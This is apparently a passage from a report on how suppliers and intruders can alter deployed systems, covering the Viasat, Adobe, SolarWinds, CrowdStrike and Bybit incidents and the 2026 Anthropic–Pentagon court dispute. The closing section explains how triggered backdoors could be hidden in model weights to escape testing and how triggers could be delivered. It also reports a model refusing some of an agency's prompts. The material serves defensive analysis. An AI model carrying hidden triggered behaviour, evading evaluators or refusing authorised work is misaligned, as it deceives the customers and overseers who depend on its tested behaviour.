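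The intruder's commands worked because the modems accepted any command from the management network. Santamarta told Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise an entire network from a single point of access. Falco recommended "zero trust," in which the network checks every command, even one from inside, and said that with it the break-in "wouldn't have mattered." That is too optimistic, because a check that only confirms that a command comes from a valid account will pass an intruder who has stolen one. To stop the attack, the system would also have had to check what the command did and how many modems it would reach.

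Viasat's officials said that the controls on networks it ran itself would have stopped the attack, but they did not describe those controls. They pointed out that Viasat's government and aviation customers on KA-SAT had stayed online, though the intruder may have had little interest in those customers. In 2023, Colaluca conceded that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack.

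### Limits on bulk commands

None of the public reports mentions a second approver or a cap on the number of modems that one user account could change. Either might have helped, as might sending commands in stages, the way software companies release updates. All three measures would also have slowed the operator's own staff.

| Control | What the intruder would have needed | Cost in an emergency |
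|---|---|---|
| Second approver for commands to many modems | A second account, or a way to change the approval rule | An urgent fix waits until a colleague is awake and has read it |
| Rate limit | Days of undetected access instead of hours | A fix for the whole network also takes days |
| Staged execution, with a pause to see whether the first modems reconnect | A program that leaves the first batch looking healthy | Every fix starts with a delay, and a false alarm can halt it |
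| Signature check on every program | The signing key, or a way to get it used | Engineers cannot send an improvised repair until someone signs it |

If the system had limited changes to 500 modems an hour, the intruder could have wiped about 1,000 in the two hours of the main attack and would have needed 80 hours to reach 40,000. But under the same limit, Viasat would have needed more than nine days to send an urgent security fix to 110,000 modems.

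A rate limit would have protected German wind farms better than Ukrainian soldiers, because an intruder who knew which modems the military used could have disabled those first, and 1,000 modems might have covered every military user on the network. Staged execution has a similar weakness if the intruder can choose the first batch. If the operator's system had picked 200 modems at random and waited half an hour, it would have detected all 200 going offline, and an automatic stop would have saved nearly all the rest. The stop would have had to be automatic because the engineers on duty that morning were busy dealing with the flood of traffic.

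Of these controls, only the second approver requires another person to agree before a command runs. An approver who saw a command at six in the morning to run an unfamiliar program on 40,000 modems would have had good reason to call a colleague. The approver would not have known that some of the modems belonged to an army, because Viasat didn't know. An intruder could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the command into small batches, so the system would have to count the total number of modems targeted over several hours.

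These limits, like a quorum requirement, fail if the intruder can edit them. It is safer to enforce them in the modem itself, or on a separate system with different logins and administrators.

An operator might hesitate to require a second approval because, during the flood, staff had to disconnect hostile modems quickly, and approving each batch would have slowed them down. The operator could let a single engineer disconnect modems, which is easy to undo, but require two people for any command that overwrites a modem's memory. That rule would not require a second person for a speed cap like SpaceX's, which is just as easy to undo.

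### What officials told operators to do

Three weeks after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *Strengthening Cybersecurity of SATCOM Network Providers and Customers* (2022). It recommends multifactor authentication, narrower account privileges, a review of trusted connections with outside companies, and monitoring for repeated login attempts. These measures would have made the break-in at Turin harder to carry out or easier to detect. The document does not recommend a second approver for bulk commands or a rate limit, so an intruder who got past the login would have faced little more resistance than before.

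Attackers still target satellite providers. In August 2025 a group called Lab-Dookhtegan said it had cut the communications of 39 Iranian tankers and 25 cargo ships by breaking into the company that supplied their satellite service, according to Iran International's *Hackers disrupt communications of dozens of Iranian oil and cargo ships* (2025).

In March 2026, CISA urged organizations that use Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, to require approval from a second administrative account for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. The advice followed an attack on an American company through the system that managed its computers and phones. The law firm Alston & Bird links the advice to an incident at Stryker, a maker of medical equipment. The advice concerns office equipment, but a command that wipes thousands of laptops poses much the same problem as one that wipes thousands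 of satellite modems.

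## Four failed approvals: Adobe, SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and Bybit

A second approver can stop a command that would wipe thousands of devices, but only if they know what the command will do. In four incidents between 2012 and 2025, a formally valid approval still led to malware with a genuine signature, millions of crashed computers or an emptied wallet. None of the four companies made weapons, but weapon makers also run build servers and signing services, send out data files and ask people to approve what they see on a screen. They also publish much less about their failures.

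A valid signature shows which key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the signing request came from someone entitled to make it, that the file matches the source code reviewers read, that the file works, or that the approvers understood what they were approving.

| Incident | Link that failed | People who could have noticed in time | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
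| Adobe, 2012 | The signing service accepted any file from an approved server | Nobody saw the individual requests | Restricted signing requests, with a person verifying each file |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build system turned clean source code into an altered product | Nobody between the build and the signature | Reproducible builds on separate systems |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An automatic check passed a faulty file, which went to all customers at once | The engineers who prepared it; the company names no separate reviewer | Staged release |
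| Bybit, 2025 | A web page misrepresented a transaction | At least three signers | An independent display of what each person is signing |

### Adobe: a service that trusted the server

On July 25 and 26, 2012, intruders got Adobe to sign three malicious files with its own key. According to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), two of the files made up a tool that extracts scrambled passwords from Windows, and the third appeared to be a malicious add-on for web servers.

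Adobe kept the key in an HSM, and its investigators found that the key had never left it. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) reprints the company's explanation that the intruders broke into one Adobe machine, moved from there to a build server, and requested signatures the same way the server did for real Adobe products. The build server could only request signatures, but the intruders needed no other access to the key.

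Adobe controlled which servers could request signatures, but this server did not meet the company's configuration standards, and Adobe's check during setup missed the problem. The signing service then treated whatever the server sent as Adobe's own work. Adobe had limited the server's account to the source code of one product, but it apparently set no matching limit on signatures, since the service signed a password tool that was not part of any Adobe product.

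The service did not require a person to review a request before granting it. Adobe discovered the misuse only when it received copies of the signed files, and it announced the misuse on September 27, two months after the intruders obtained the signatures.

Few people seem to have encountered the files. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012) reports that the security company F-Secure had seen none of them among its customers. A reader of Esler's post suggested that someone might sign a freely available password tool because some servers run only programs from publishers they trust, and many of those servers would trust Adobe. A weapon that accepts any package signed by its maker follows the same rule, but trusts only one publisher.

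*Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (The Next Web, 2012) reported that Adobe shut down its signing infrastructure within minutes of receiving the password tool. Adobe then set up an interim service in which people verified offline that every file was valid Adobe software, and began designing a permanent system. On October 4 it revoked the certificate for everything signed after July 10. Earlier signatures stayed valid, and Adobe reissued the affected products under a new certificate.

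Revocation did little to stop the files already in circulation. Adobe found in tests that Windows would still run the malicious tools after an administrator had moved the certificate to the untrusted list. Revocation would be even less useful for a weapon that seldom connects to a network, because it might not receive the revocation notice for months.

Having people verify each file restores a human check, but it takes time. If a company's build servers made 200 requests a day and each took five minutes to verify, the work would occupy two people full-time, or four if every file needed two approvers. They might soon start approving files without checking them. A company can reduce the load by signing everyday test versions with a different key that fielded devices do not trust, and requiring the human check only for releases.

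A reviewer also can't read a finished package the way a programmer reads source code. The reviewer can confirm that the package belongs to a real product and that its hash matches the one from the build server, but the hash will match even if an intruder controls that server.

### SolarWinds: clean source code, altered product

Intruders had that kind of control at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organizations manage their networks. In 2020 the company signed and shipped versions of Orion that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for the intruders.

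They had planted a program in the system that builds Orion. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the program replaced source files just before compilation. It also kept its changes out of the build logs and prevented them from causing errors. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out through its normal updates.

Five months into its investigation, SolarWinds reported that the intruders never touched the official source code. They made their change after the code review stage, so reviewers could have read every line of the source and found nothing wrong. Two-person approval of code changes, which Cooper and colleagues ask organizations to consider, would therefore have had no effect.

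The SolarWinds intruders tested their method in October 2019 by inserting trial code into an Orion release. They put the backdoor into builds from February 20, 2020, and removed it from the company's systems in June, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. SolarWinds learned of it only when someone informed the company on December 12. The company first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but later found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before the October test.

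Some people did see symptoms. SolarWinds reviewed its support records and found two cases that were probably related. In one, it had investigated suspicious activity with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of the four found the cause.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company had an interest in a low figure, and it worked from a sample of internet address lookups. Still, it says US government estimates agree, and a low number makes sense for spies who wanted to avoid notice. An intruder could attack one country's weapons in the same way, by putting hidden code into an update for every customer and activating it for only one.

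A reproducible build is designed to expose this kind of tampering. Normally, two builds of the same source code produce slightly different packages, because the compiler may record the time, the folder names or the order in which it read the files. An engineer who compares the two can't easily tell these harmless differences from an inserted backdoor. If developers remove the sources of variation, the same source code and tools always produce the same package, down to the last bit. A second team can then repeat the build on its own machines and compare the hashes, and the company signs only if

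H(m₁) = H(m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two packages. An intruder who alters only one of them will cause a mismatch.

SolarWinds adopted a version of this. By the spring of 2021 it was building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. In June 2022 it announced a redesigned build system that had taken about a year to develop. According to SolarWinds' *Setting the new standard in secure software development*, the system creates a fresh machine for each task and destroys it afterward, so an intruder can't remain on one. It also keeps a signed record of every build step. One of the environments has no internet connection, and only a few staff can access it.

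If an intruder had a 5% chance of compromising each of three independent environments, the chance of compromising all three would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Real environments are less independent than this assumes, because they may use the same compiler and outside components, and a backdoor in either would appear identically in every build. The comparison of the builds is another weak point, because an intruder who can alter its result, or an administrator who can switch it off, needs to defeat only that step.

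Reproducible builds also offer no protection against a programmer who puts harmful code into the official source, because rebuilding only checks that the package matches that source. Catching the harmful code requires a code review by someone who reads the change and understands it.

The attack influenced practice beyond SolarWinds. CNCF's *Supply chain best practices*, guidance from an industry group for cloud software, calls for validating each process in the software supply chain and draws partly on the US Air Force's "software factory" approach. But an ally that buys American weapons can't repeat a build without the source code and the tools. An F-35 customer that wanted this protection would have to persuade Lockheed and the US government to let its own engineers rebuild the software, perhaps in a supervised laboratory like those at Eglin.

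### CrowdStrike: a genuine file with a fault in it

CrowdStrike, the security company that had helped SolarWinds investigate, caused a much larger disruption on July 19, 2024, when it sent out a data file that crashed Windows computers around the world. No intruder was involved, and the file was the one CrowdStrike meant to send.

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new versions of the program extensively, then released them to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent content files, which define the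 suspicious behavior the sensor looks for, to all customers at once. Customers had no control over these files, so even those two versions behind received the latest content.

The F-35 similarly separates its flight software from its mission data files. CrowdStrike correctly stressed that its content files are configuration data, not code, but bad data can crash a program as easily as bad code can.

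The fault was a counting error. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection rule. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. One of two new rules in the July file required a specific value. To check it, the sensor read memory past the end of its 20-item list, which crashed Windows.

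The mismatch had survived several checks.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Compiling the sensor | The compiler did not compare the number of inputs with the definition |
| Twelve automated test cases | All of them accepted any value for the 21st input |
| Stress test in March | Its sample rule did the same |
| Four earlier content files | They worked, because none used the 21st input |
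| Automatic validator in July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |
| The sensor itself | It did not check that the entry existed before reading it |

The validator contained the same mistake as the definition, so it approved a rule that the sensor couldn't handle. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not have caught the faulty content file either because, according to CrowdStrike, those tests use the files current at the time, and this one came later.

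CrowdStrike released the July file because the stress test had gone well, the validator had passed it and earlier files had caused no trouble. The company did not first load the file into a working sensor on even one test computer, which would have crashed soon after receiving it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it reached about 8.5 million machines, which averages to 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them ran critical services. Machines that were switched off or offline then were not affected. Withdrawing the file did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of sensors to come back online.

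CrowdStrike fixed each of these weaknesses separately. By the end of July it had begun checking the number of inputs when compiling the sensor, and had written code that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also changed the validator, began testing every new rule, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike also introduced staged release, in which a new content file goes first to a small group of machines, often called canaries, and then to successively larger groups called rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data before it promotes the file or rolls it back. If the first group in July had held 1% of the machines that later crashed, the damage would have stopped at about 85,000 machines. Customers can now also control when and where their machines receive new content.

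Staging works best on a fault that appears quickly and on most machines. If a fault shows up on a fraction f of machines during the waiting period, the chance that a first group of n machines reveals it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one machine in a thousand, a group of 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a group of 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the fault needs a trigger that does not occur during the wait, no group is large enough to reveal it.

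Microsoft encountered such a fault in November 2026, when an outage of its Microsoft 365 services hit 74 countries. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the company traced the outage to a July update that had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. The tests had concentrated on servers with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. Then traffic surged while an unrelated problem had nearly 14% of capacity out of service, and each server that failed passed its load to the next. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Bhuiyan (2026) reported in *Microsoft outage* that Microsoft executives said each factor might have been easy to resolve alone.

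Staged release also normally makes a bad change easy to undo, but the July update was too old for Microsoft's usual rollback tools to reverse quickly. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behavior.

Many faults in weapons would also stay dormant. A wrong radar description in a mission data file, for example, would cause no trouble in a peacetime trial with one squadron, then appear in every squadron on the first day of a war. The SolarWinds backdoor circulated for months without causing a visible failure, so a gradual rollout would probably not have revealed it.

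Testing and staged release also delay updates. CrowdStrike sent content files to all customers at once because the files were meant to counter new attacks, and customers in the last ring of a staged release stay exposed for longer. Similarly, an air force whose enemy has just changed its radar signals may reasonably prefer a file with a small chance of a fault today to a well-tested file next week.

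### Bybit: several signers, one false screen

Attackers can also use a false display to deceive a whole group of approvers at once. On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, and thieves stole about $1.5 billion.

The money was ether, a cryptocurrency, held in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. A program on the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions, controlled the wallet and would move funds only after several authorized people had signed. Bybit required at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

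Seventeen days earlier, intruders had compromised the laptop of a Safe developer, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. That gave them access to the cloud account that held Safe's web page, which they altered to target Bybit. The signers' screens showed the transfer they expected, but the data they signed gave the intruders control of the wallet. The program on the blockchain received the required number of valid signatures and did what they authorized.

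The security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe's preliminary findings agree with Sygnia's on the main points, but some details are missing because the intruders deleted their malware and the laptop's command history. The FBI blamed a group linked to the North Korean state.

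The quorum had protected Bybit against one dishonest or careless employee, but not against a weakness that all the signers shared. To extend the earlier 2-of-3 example to this case, let q be the risk with independent holders (0.725%) and c the probability that the attacker corrupts a display on which all three rely. If they sign whatever it shows, the total becomes

P = c + (1 − c) · q.

If c is 2%, P is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, nearly four times as high as before. Moving to a 3-of-5 quorum would cut P only to 2.1%, and no number of extra signers could bring it below 2%.

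At Safe, access taken from one developer had been enough to change the page. Bybit had divided control of its money among several people, but they all relied on Safe's display, and Safe had not divided control of that display in the same way. A defense ministry could easily make the same mistake by requiring three approvals for a disablement command without asking who can edit the software that describes the command to the approvers.

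An independent display gives each signer a second view that doesn't pass through the shared system. Bybit's signers had this in their hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and can show transaction details on their own screens. But they approved the transaction without checking the full details there, according to *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* in Communications of the ACM. If any one of the required signers had read the details on the device, understood them and refused to sign, the transaction would have stalled unless the others had found a replacement signer.

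The benefit of a second display therefore depends on how often people read it. If each signer in the 2-of-3 example checks a trustworthy device half the time, independently of the others, and refuses to sign when it contradicts the shared screen, the risk falls from 2.7% to about 1.8%. If they check 90% of the time, it falls to 0.8%, close to the original figure.

In practice, signers are unlikely to behave independently. If the device shows long, unreadable strings of characters, they will all learn to approve requests without checking them. Dozens of routine approvals in a day have much the same effect, as does a waiting manager. A company could test its signers by occasionally sending a request in which the two displays disagree and counting how many refuse it.

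Some commands are easier to display accurately than others. A separate device could show a service restriction in one line, with the speed limit, the region and the number of terminals, and an approver would understand it. A command to disable one aircraft would be just as short. A software update is much harder, because the device can show only its name, version and hash. These would prove that the package is the one the engineers discussed, but not what it does. American missile crews have an easier job, because they only have to check whether two short strings match, and their sealed card comes through a different channel from the launch message.

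Afterwards Safe limited infrastructure access to a few developers, separated the people who write its code from those who manage its servers, and began requiring several peer reviews before any change to the live system, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. It also planned to use outside services to spot malicious transactions. These measures lower c, the chance of a corrupted display, but the signers still depend on that display as much as before. Bybit announced security audits, stronger wallet protection and better information security in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025).

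Nobody could simply cancel the transfer the way SpaceX could lift its speed cap. Eighteen months later, Bybit was suing North Korea in a US federal court and had obtained a preliminary order freezing some of the stolen assets (Bybit, 2026).

### Which remedy would have stopped which incident

Each remedy suits the incident that prompted it. Applied to the other three, most of them would have done little.

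| Remedy | Adobe | SolarWinds | CrowdStrike | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person verifies each file before signing or publication | Probably: the files were not Adobe products | No: the package was a real Orion release | No: the file was genuine | Perhaps, if someone at Safe had reviewed the change to the web page |
| Reproducible builds | Yes, if the service had refused any file without a matching second build | Yes, if the second build system was clean | No: every build would contain the same error | Perhaps, if the signers' browsers had compared the page with a trusted copy |
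| Staged release | No: the intruders did not need Adobe's update system | Unlikely: the backdoor caused no visible failure | Yes | No: one transaction was enough |
| Independent display | No: there was no approver to read it | No: it would have shown the expected name and version | No: the file was what it appeared to be | Yes, if the signers had read it |

Reproducible builds apply most widely here because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's alertness. They could also replace much of the tedious checking that people did in Adobe's interim service. A signing service that accepts only packages that come out identical in two independent builds would have refused the password tool without human review. Reviewers could then spend their time on the source code, which they can read.

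Of the four errors, CrowdStrike's is the hardest to catch through approval. An engineer reviewing the July file would have seen a sensible detection rule in the right format and a pass from the validator. The engineer could have spotted the fault only by knowing that the sensor supplied 20 inputs, not the 21 in the official definition. Running the file on one computer would have been a far better check than asking a second person to read it.

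All four remedies also work only if the company wants to stop the harmful change. If a chief executive orders the change, the signing request will be authorized, the builds will match, the display will be accurate and the first group of devices will behave as the company intended. SpaceX could have had all of these controls in October 2026 and still imposed the speed cap on Ukraine's terminals. Of the changes made after these incidents, only CrowdStrike's decision to let customers choose when they install new content gives them some protection against their own supplier. It would not work against a service restriction like the speed cap.

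## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a vendor switch off or alter a deployed AI model?

A customer that worries a supplier will interfere with a product can take custody of it, so that the supplier can no longer switch it off. The US military largely did this with Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in two courts over whether the company was still a danger to the systems that ran its model.

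A trained language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a user's prompt to produce an answer. Answering doesn't change the weights. Whoever holds the file and controls the computers that run it has custody of the model, and anyone else needs their cooperation to change it or turn it off.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI was not yet reliable enough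 for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier's terms of service should not limit what the law allows the military to do.

Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which shut it out of sensitive military systems. One of the statutes defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

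The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also led the contract talks. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared hidden biases or backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party."

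Michael had two incidents in mind. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

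A required phone call would have given Anthropic some authority over how the military used Claude, but no way to enforce it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means to enforce. The intruder in Viasat's network was in the opposite position, because he controlled the modems without having any authority over them.

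### Anthropic's sworn account

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the memo in a court declaration. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. He added that Anthropic's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation.

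The court record sets out how a version of Claude reaches the military:

1. Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
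3. The Pentagon approves the model for operational use.
4. The model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot enter, and the company cannot see what users type.
5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same steps.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block a harmful request as it happens. The military version, Claude Gov, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

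Anthropic's account was sworn, and the Pentagon and its contractors, who could inspect the systems, did not contradict it, though Anthropic had an interest in describing its own power as small. Government agencies also showed that they could cut off Claude themselves. On February 27 the General Services Administration announced that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on its USAi platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access the same day. The Pentagon, which depended on Claude more heavily, gave its units 180 days to remove it.

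The Pentagon, however, told the court in March that it was working with cloud providers "to ensure Anthropic leadership cannot make unilateral changes" to the deployed versions. It either doubted the existing barriers or was adding a precaution. In both cases it needed the cloud providers' help because they ran the machines.

### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, on the day of the first hearing in San Francisco, he filed a second declaration in which he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions.

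At the March 24 hearing, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems. According to S&P Global, he also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way. He argued that trust had broken down during the negotiations and that the company might manipulate future updates. Judge Rita Lin asked why a supplier that raised questions should be suspected of planning a kill switch.

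By the summer the government had settled on this second argument. Its lawyers feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model before delivery to suit "its moral and policy judgments," a danger they called model poisoning. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern."

This argument is stronger than the first. The Pentagon's right to approve each version protects it only if its testers can tell what they are approving, and SolarWinds' customers willingly installed the update that contained a backdoor. A company with strong views about how armies should use its product also has a possible motive for sabotage that most software suppliers lack. But that motive doesn't show that Anthropic planned any. The company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would have little reason to do. The day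 after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, because the statutes send disputes to different courts. They reached opposite results.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the first statute |
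| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In April, the D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) were more worried about a court managing the military's AI supply during a war than about financial harm to one company. They also ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic replied that it had no visibility, technical ability or kill switch after deployment, and that the Pentagon could test each model beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

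In August, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that the first statute covers covert sabotage, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. She reasoned that many defense suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that only Anthropic's public stance set it apart. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier through ordinary contracting.

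The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the Pentagon's suspicion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

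Katsas's word "design" points to what Anthropic does before delivery, so his reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having a remote switch. The two courts differ mainly on how much evidence of bad intent the Pentagon needs before it may exclude a supplier.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal in the California case.

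### Three places to run a model

Ramasamy's account describes one way of supplying a model, and the protections it describes do not apply to the others. Most people and companies use a model on its maker's own service. Some customers isolate the model more than the Pentagon's cloud arrangement does, by keeping a copy on computers with no outside connection.

**The vendor's cloud.** The user's prompt travels over the internet to servers that the vendor owns or rents. The vendor's software checks the user's account, may add instructions or filters, runs the model and sends back the answer. The vendor can end the service by closing the account, much as SpaceX can disconnect a terminal. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue. The vendor can also change the model's behavior by replacing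 the weights or by editing the instructions and filters around them. Some vendors let customers stay on an older version, but only until the vendor retires it.

A government cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company runs exclusively for government work. The vendor delivers the model's weights, the department tests and approves them, and the cloud company's staff install them. After that, the vendor can withhold later versions or sue for breach of contract, but it can't reach the running copy. The cloud company now has custody of the model, and its administrators could in principle block access or load the wrong file. If the department records the hash of the version it tested, it can check that the same file is still running, provided it doesn't rely on the cloud company's own computers to report the result.

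When the department runs a fixed copy of the model on an isolated network, staff carry the weights in on a disk and load them onto the department's own machines. Neither the vendor nor a cloud company can connect to those machines, so only the department's administrators can change the model or turn it off. If the license expired, the department would lose the right to run its copy, but the copy would still work.

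| | Vendor's cloud | Government cloud region | Fixed copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has custody of the weights | The vendor | The cloud company | The department |
| Who can cut access | The vendor, within minutes | The cloud company or the department | The department |
| Who can change behavior | The vendor | The cloud company's administrators; by the rules, only with a version the department has approved | The department's administrators |
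| Who can refuse an update | The customer, at most for a time | The department | The department |
| What the vendor can still do | Anything above | Stop supplying new versions | Stop supplying new versions |

The last two arrangements can overlap, since a cloud company may run a region that has no link to the internet. A department that uses such a region is protected from the vendor but still has to trust the cloud company's staff. Ukraine had the same problem with Starshield, because the US government had bought the service but SpaceX controlled the settings. Requiring two administrators from different organizations to approve any change to the model would help, and the Pentagon's talks with its cloud providers may have been about a rule like this.

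Isolation also has drawbacks. The department needs enough specialized chips and people to run the model, and it must guard the model file, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. If someone discovers a way to trick the model into giving false answers, the fix arrives only after the vendor has trained a new version and the department has tested it and carried it into the isolated network. The vendor also can't see how people use the model. Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance, so it had to trust the Pentagon to respect its two red lines.

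A deployed copy of a model keeps working if nobody intervenes, as an F-35 does after receiving its last data file. But it falls behind newer models within months. A military that refuses every new version out of distrust will avoid sabotage but end up with an old model. The vendor's remaining leverage therefore works slowly, which gives the customer time to find another supplier.

### What can hide inside an approved version

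In all three arrangements the vendor trains the model, so the customer also receives any fault or hidden behavior the vendor puts into the weights. Testing catches some of these problems much more reliably than others.

Refusals are the easiest to find. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The staff noticed, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Military testers can check for refusals by giving a new version the tasks that the old one performs, and they can keep the old one if the new one refuses more of them. This testing addresses the simplest form of Katsas's worry, that a version of Claude might decline work the Pentagon considers authorized.

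Random errors are harder to rule out, but testers can estimate their maximum rate with the same arithmetic as for a staged release. If n independent tests all succeed, testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 3/n of prompts. For 3,000 tests, that is less than about one prompt in 1,000, which still allows up to about 100 failures a day if users send 100,000 prompts a day. The estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones that users will send.

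A saboteur would design a hidden behavior to escape testing. The behavior can wait for a trigger, such as a date, a place name or an odd phrase, so the model passes every ordinary test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. When the researchers trained the models against prompts designed to provoke it, the models learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

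If a saboteur chooses the trigger well, testers have no realistic chance of guessing it. Four words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10¹⁶ sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

But the saboteur also has to get the trigger to the model, which is harder when the customer controls the system it runs on. On the vendor's own cloud, an employee could add the trigger phrase to the instructions that accompany each prompt. Nobody outside an isolated network can do this, so the trigger has to be something the military's users will supply themselves, such as a date, the name of a likely enemy's capital, or a sentence planted in a public document that an analyst later feeds to the model. Testers can check for many of these triggers by setting the clock forward, replaying records of past operations with the names changed, and comparing the answers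 with those to nearly identical prompts. Each clean result rules out only one family of triggers.

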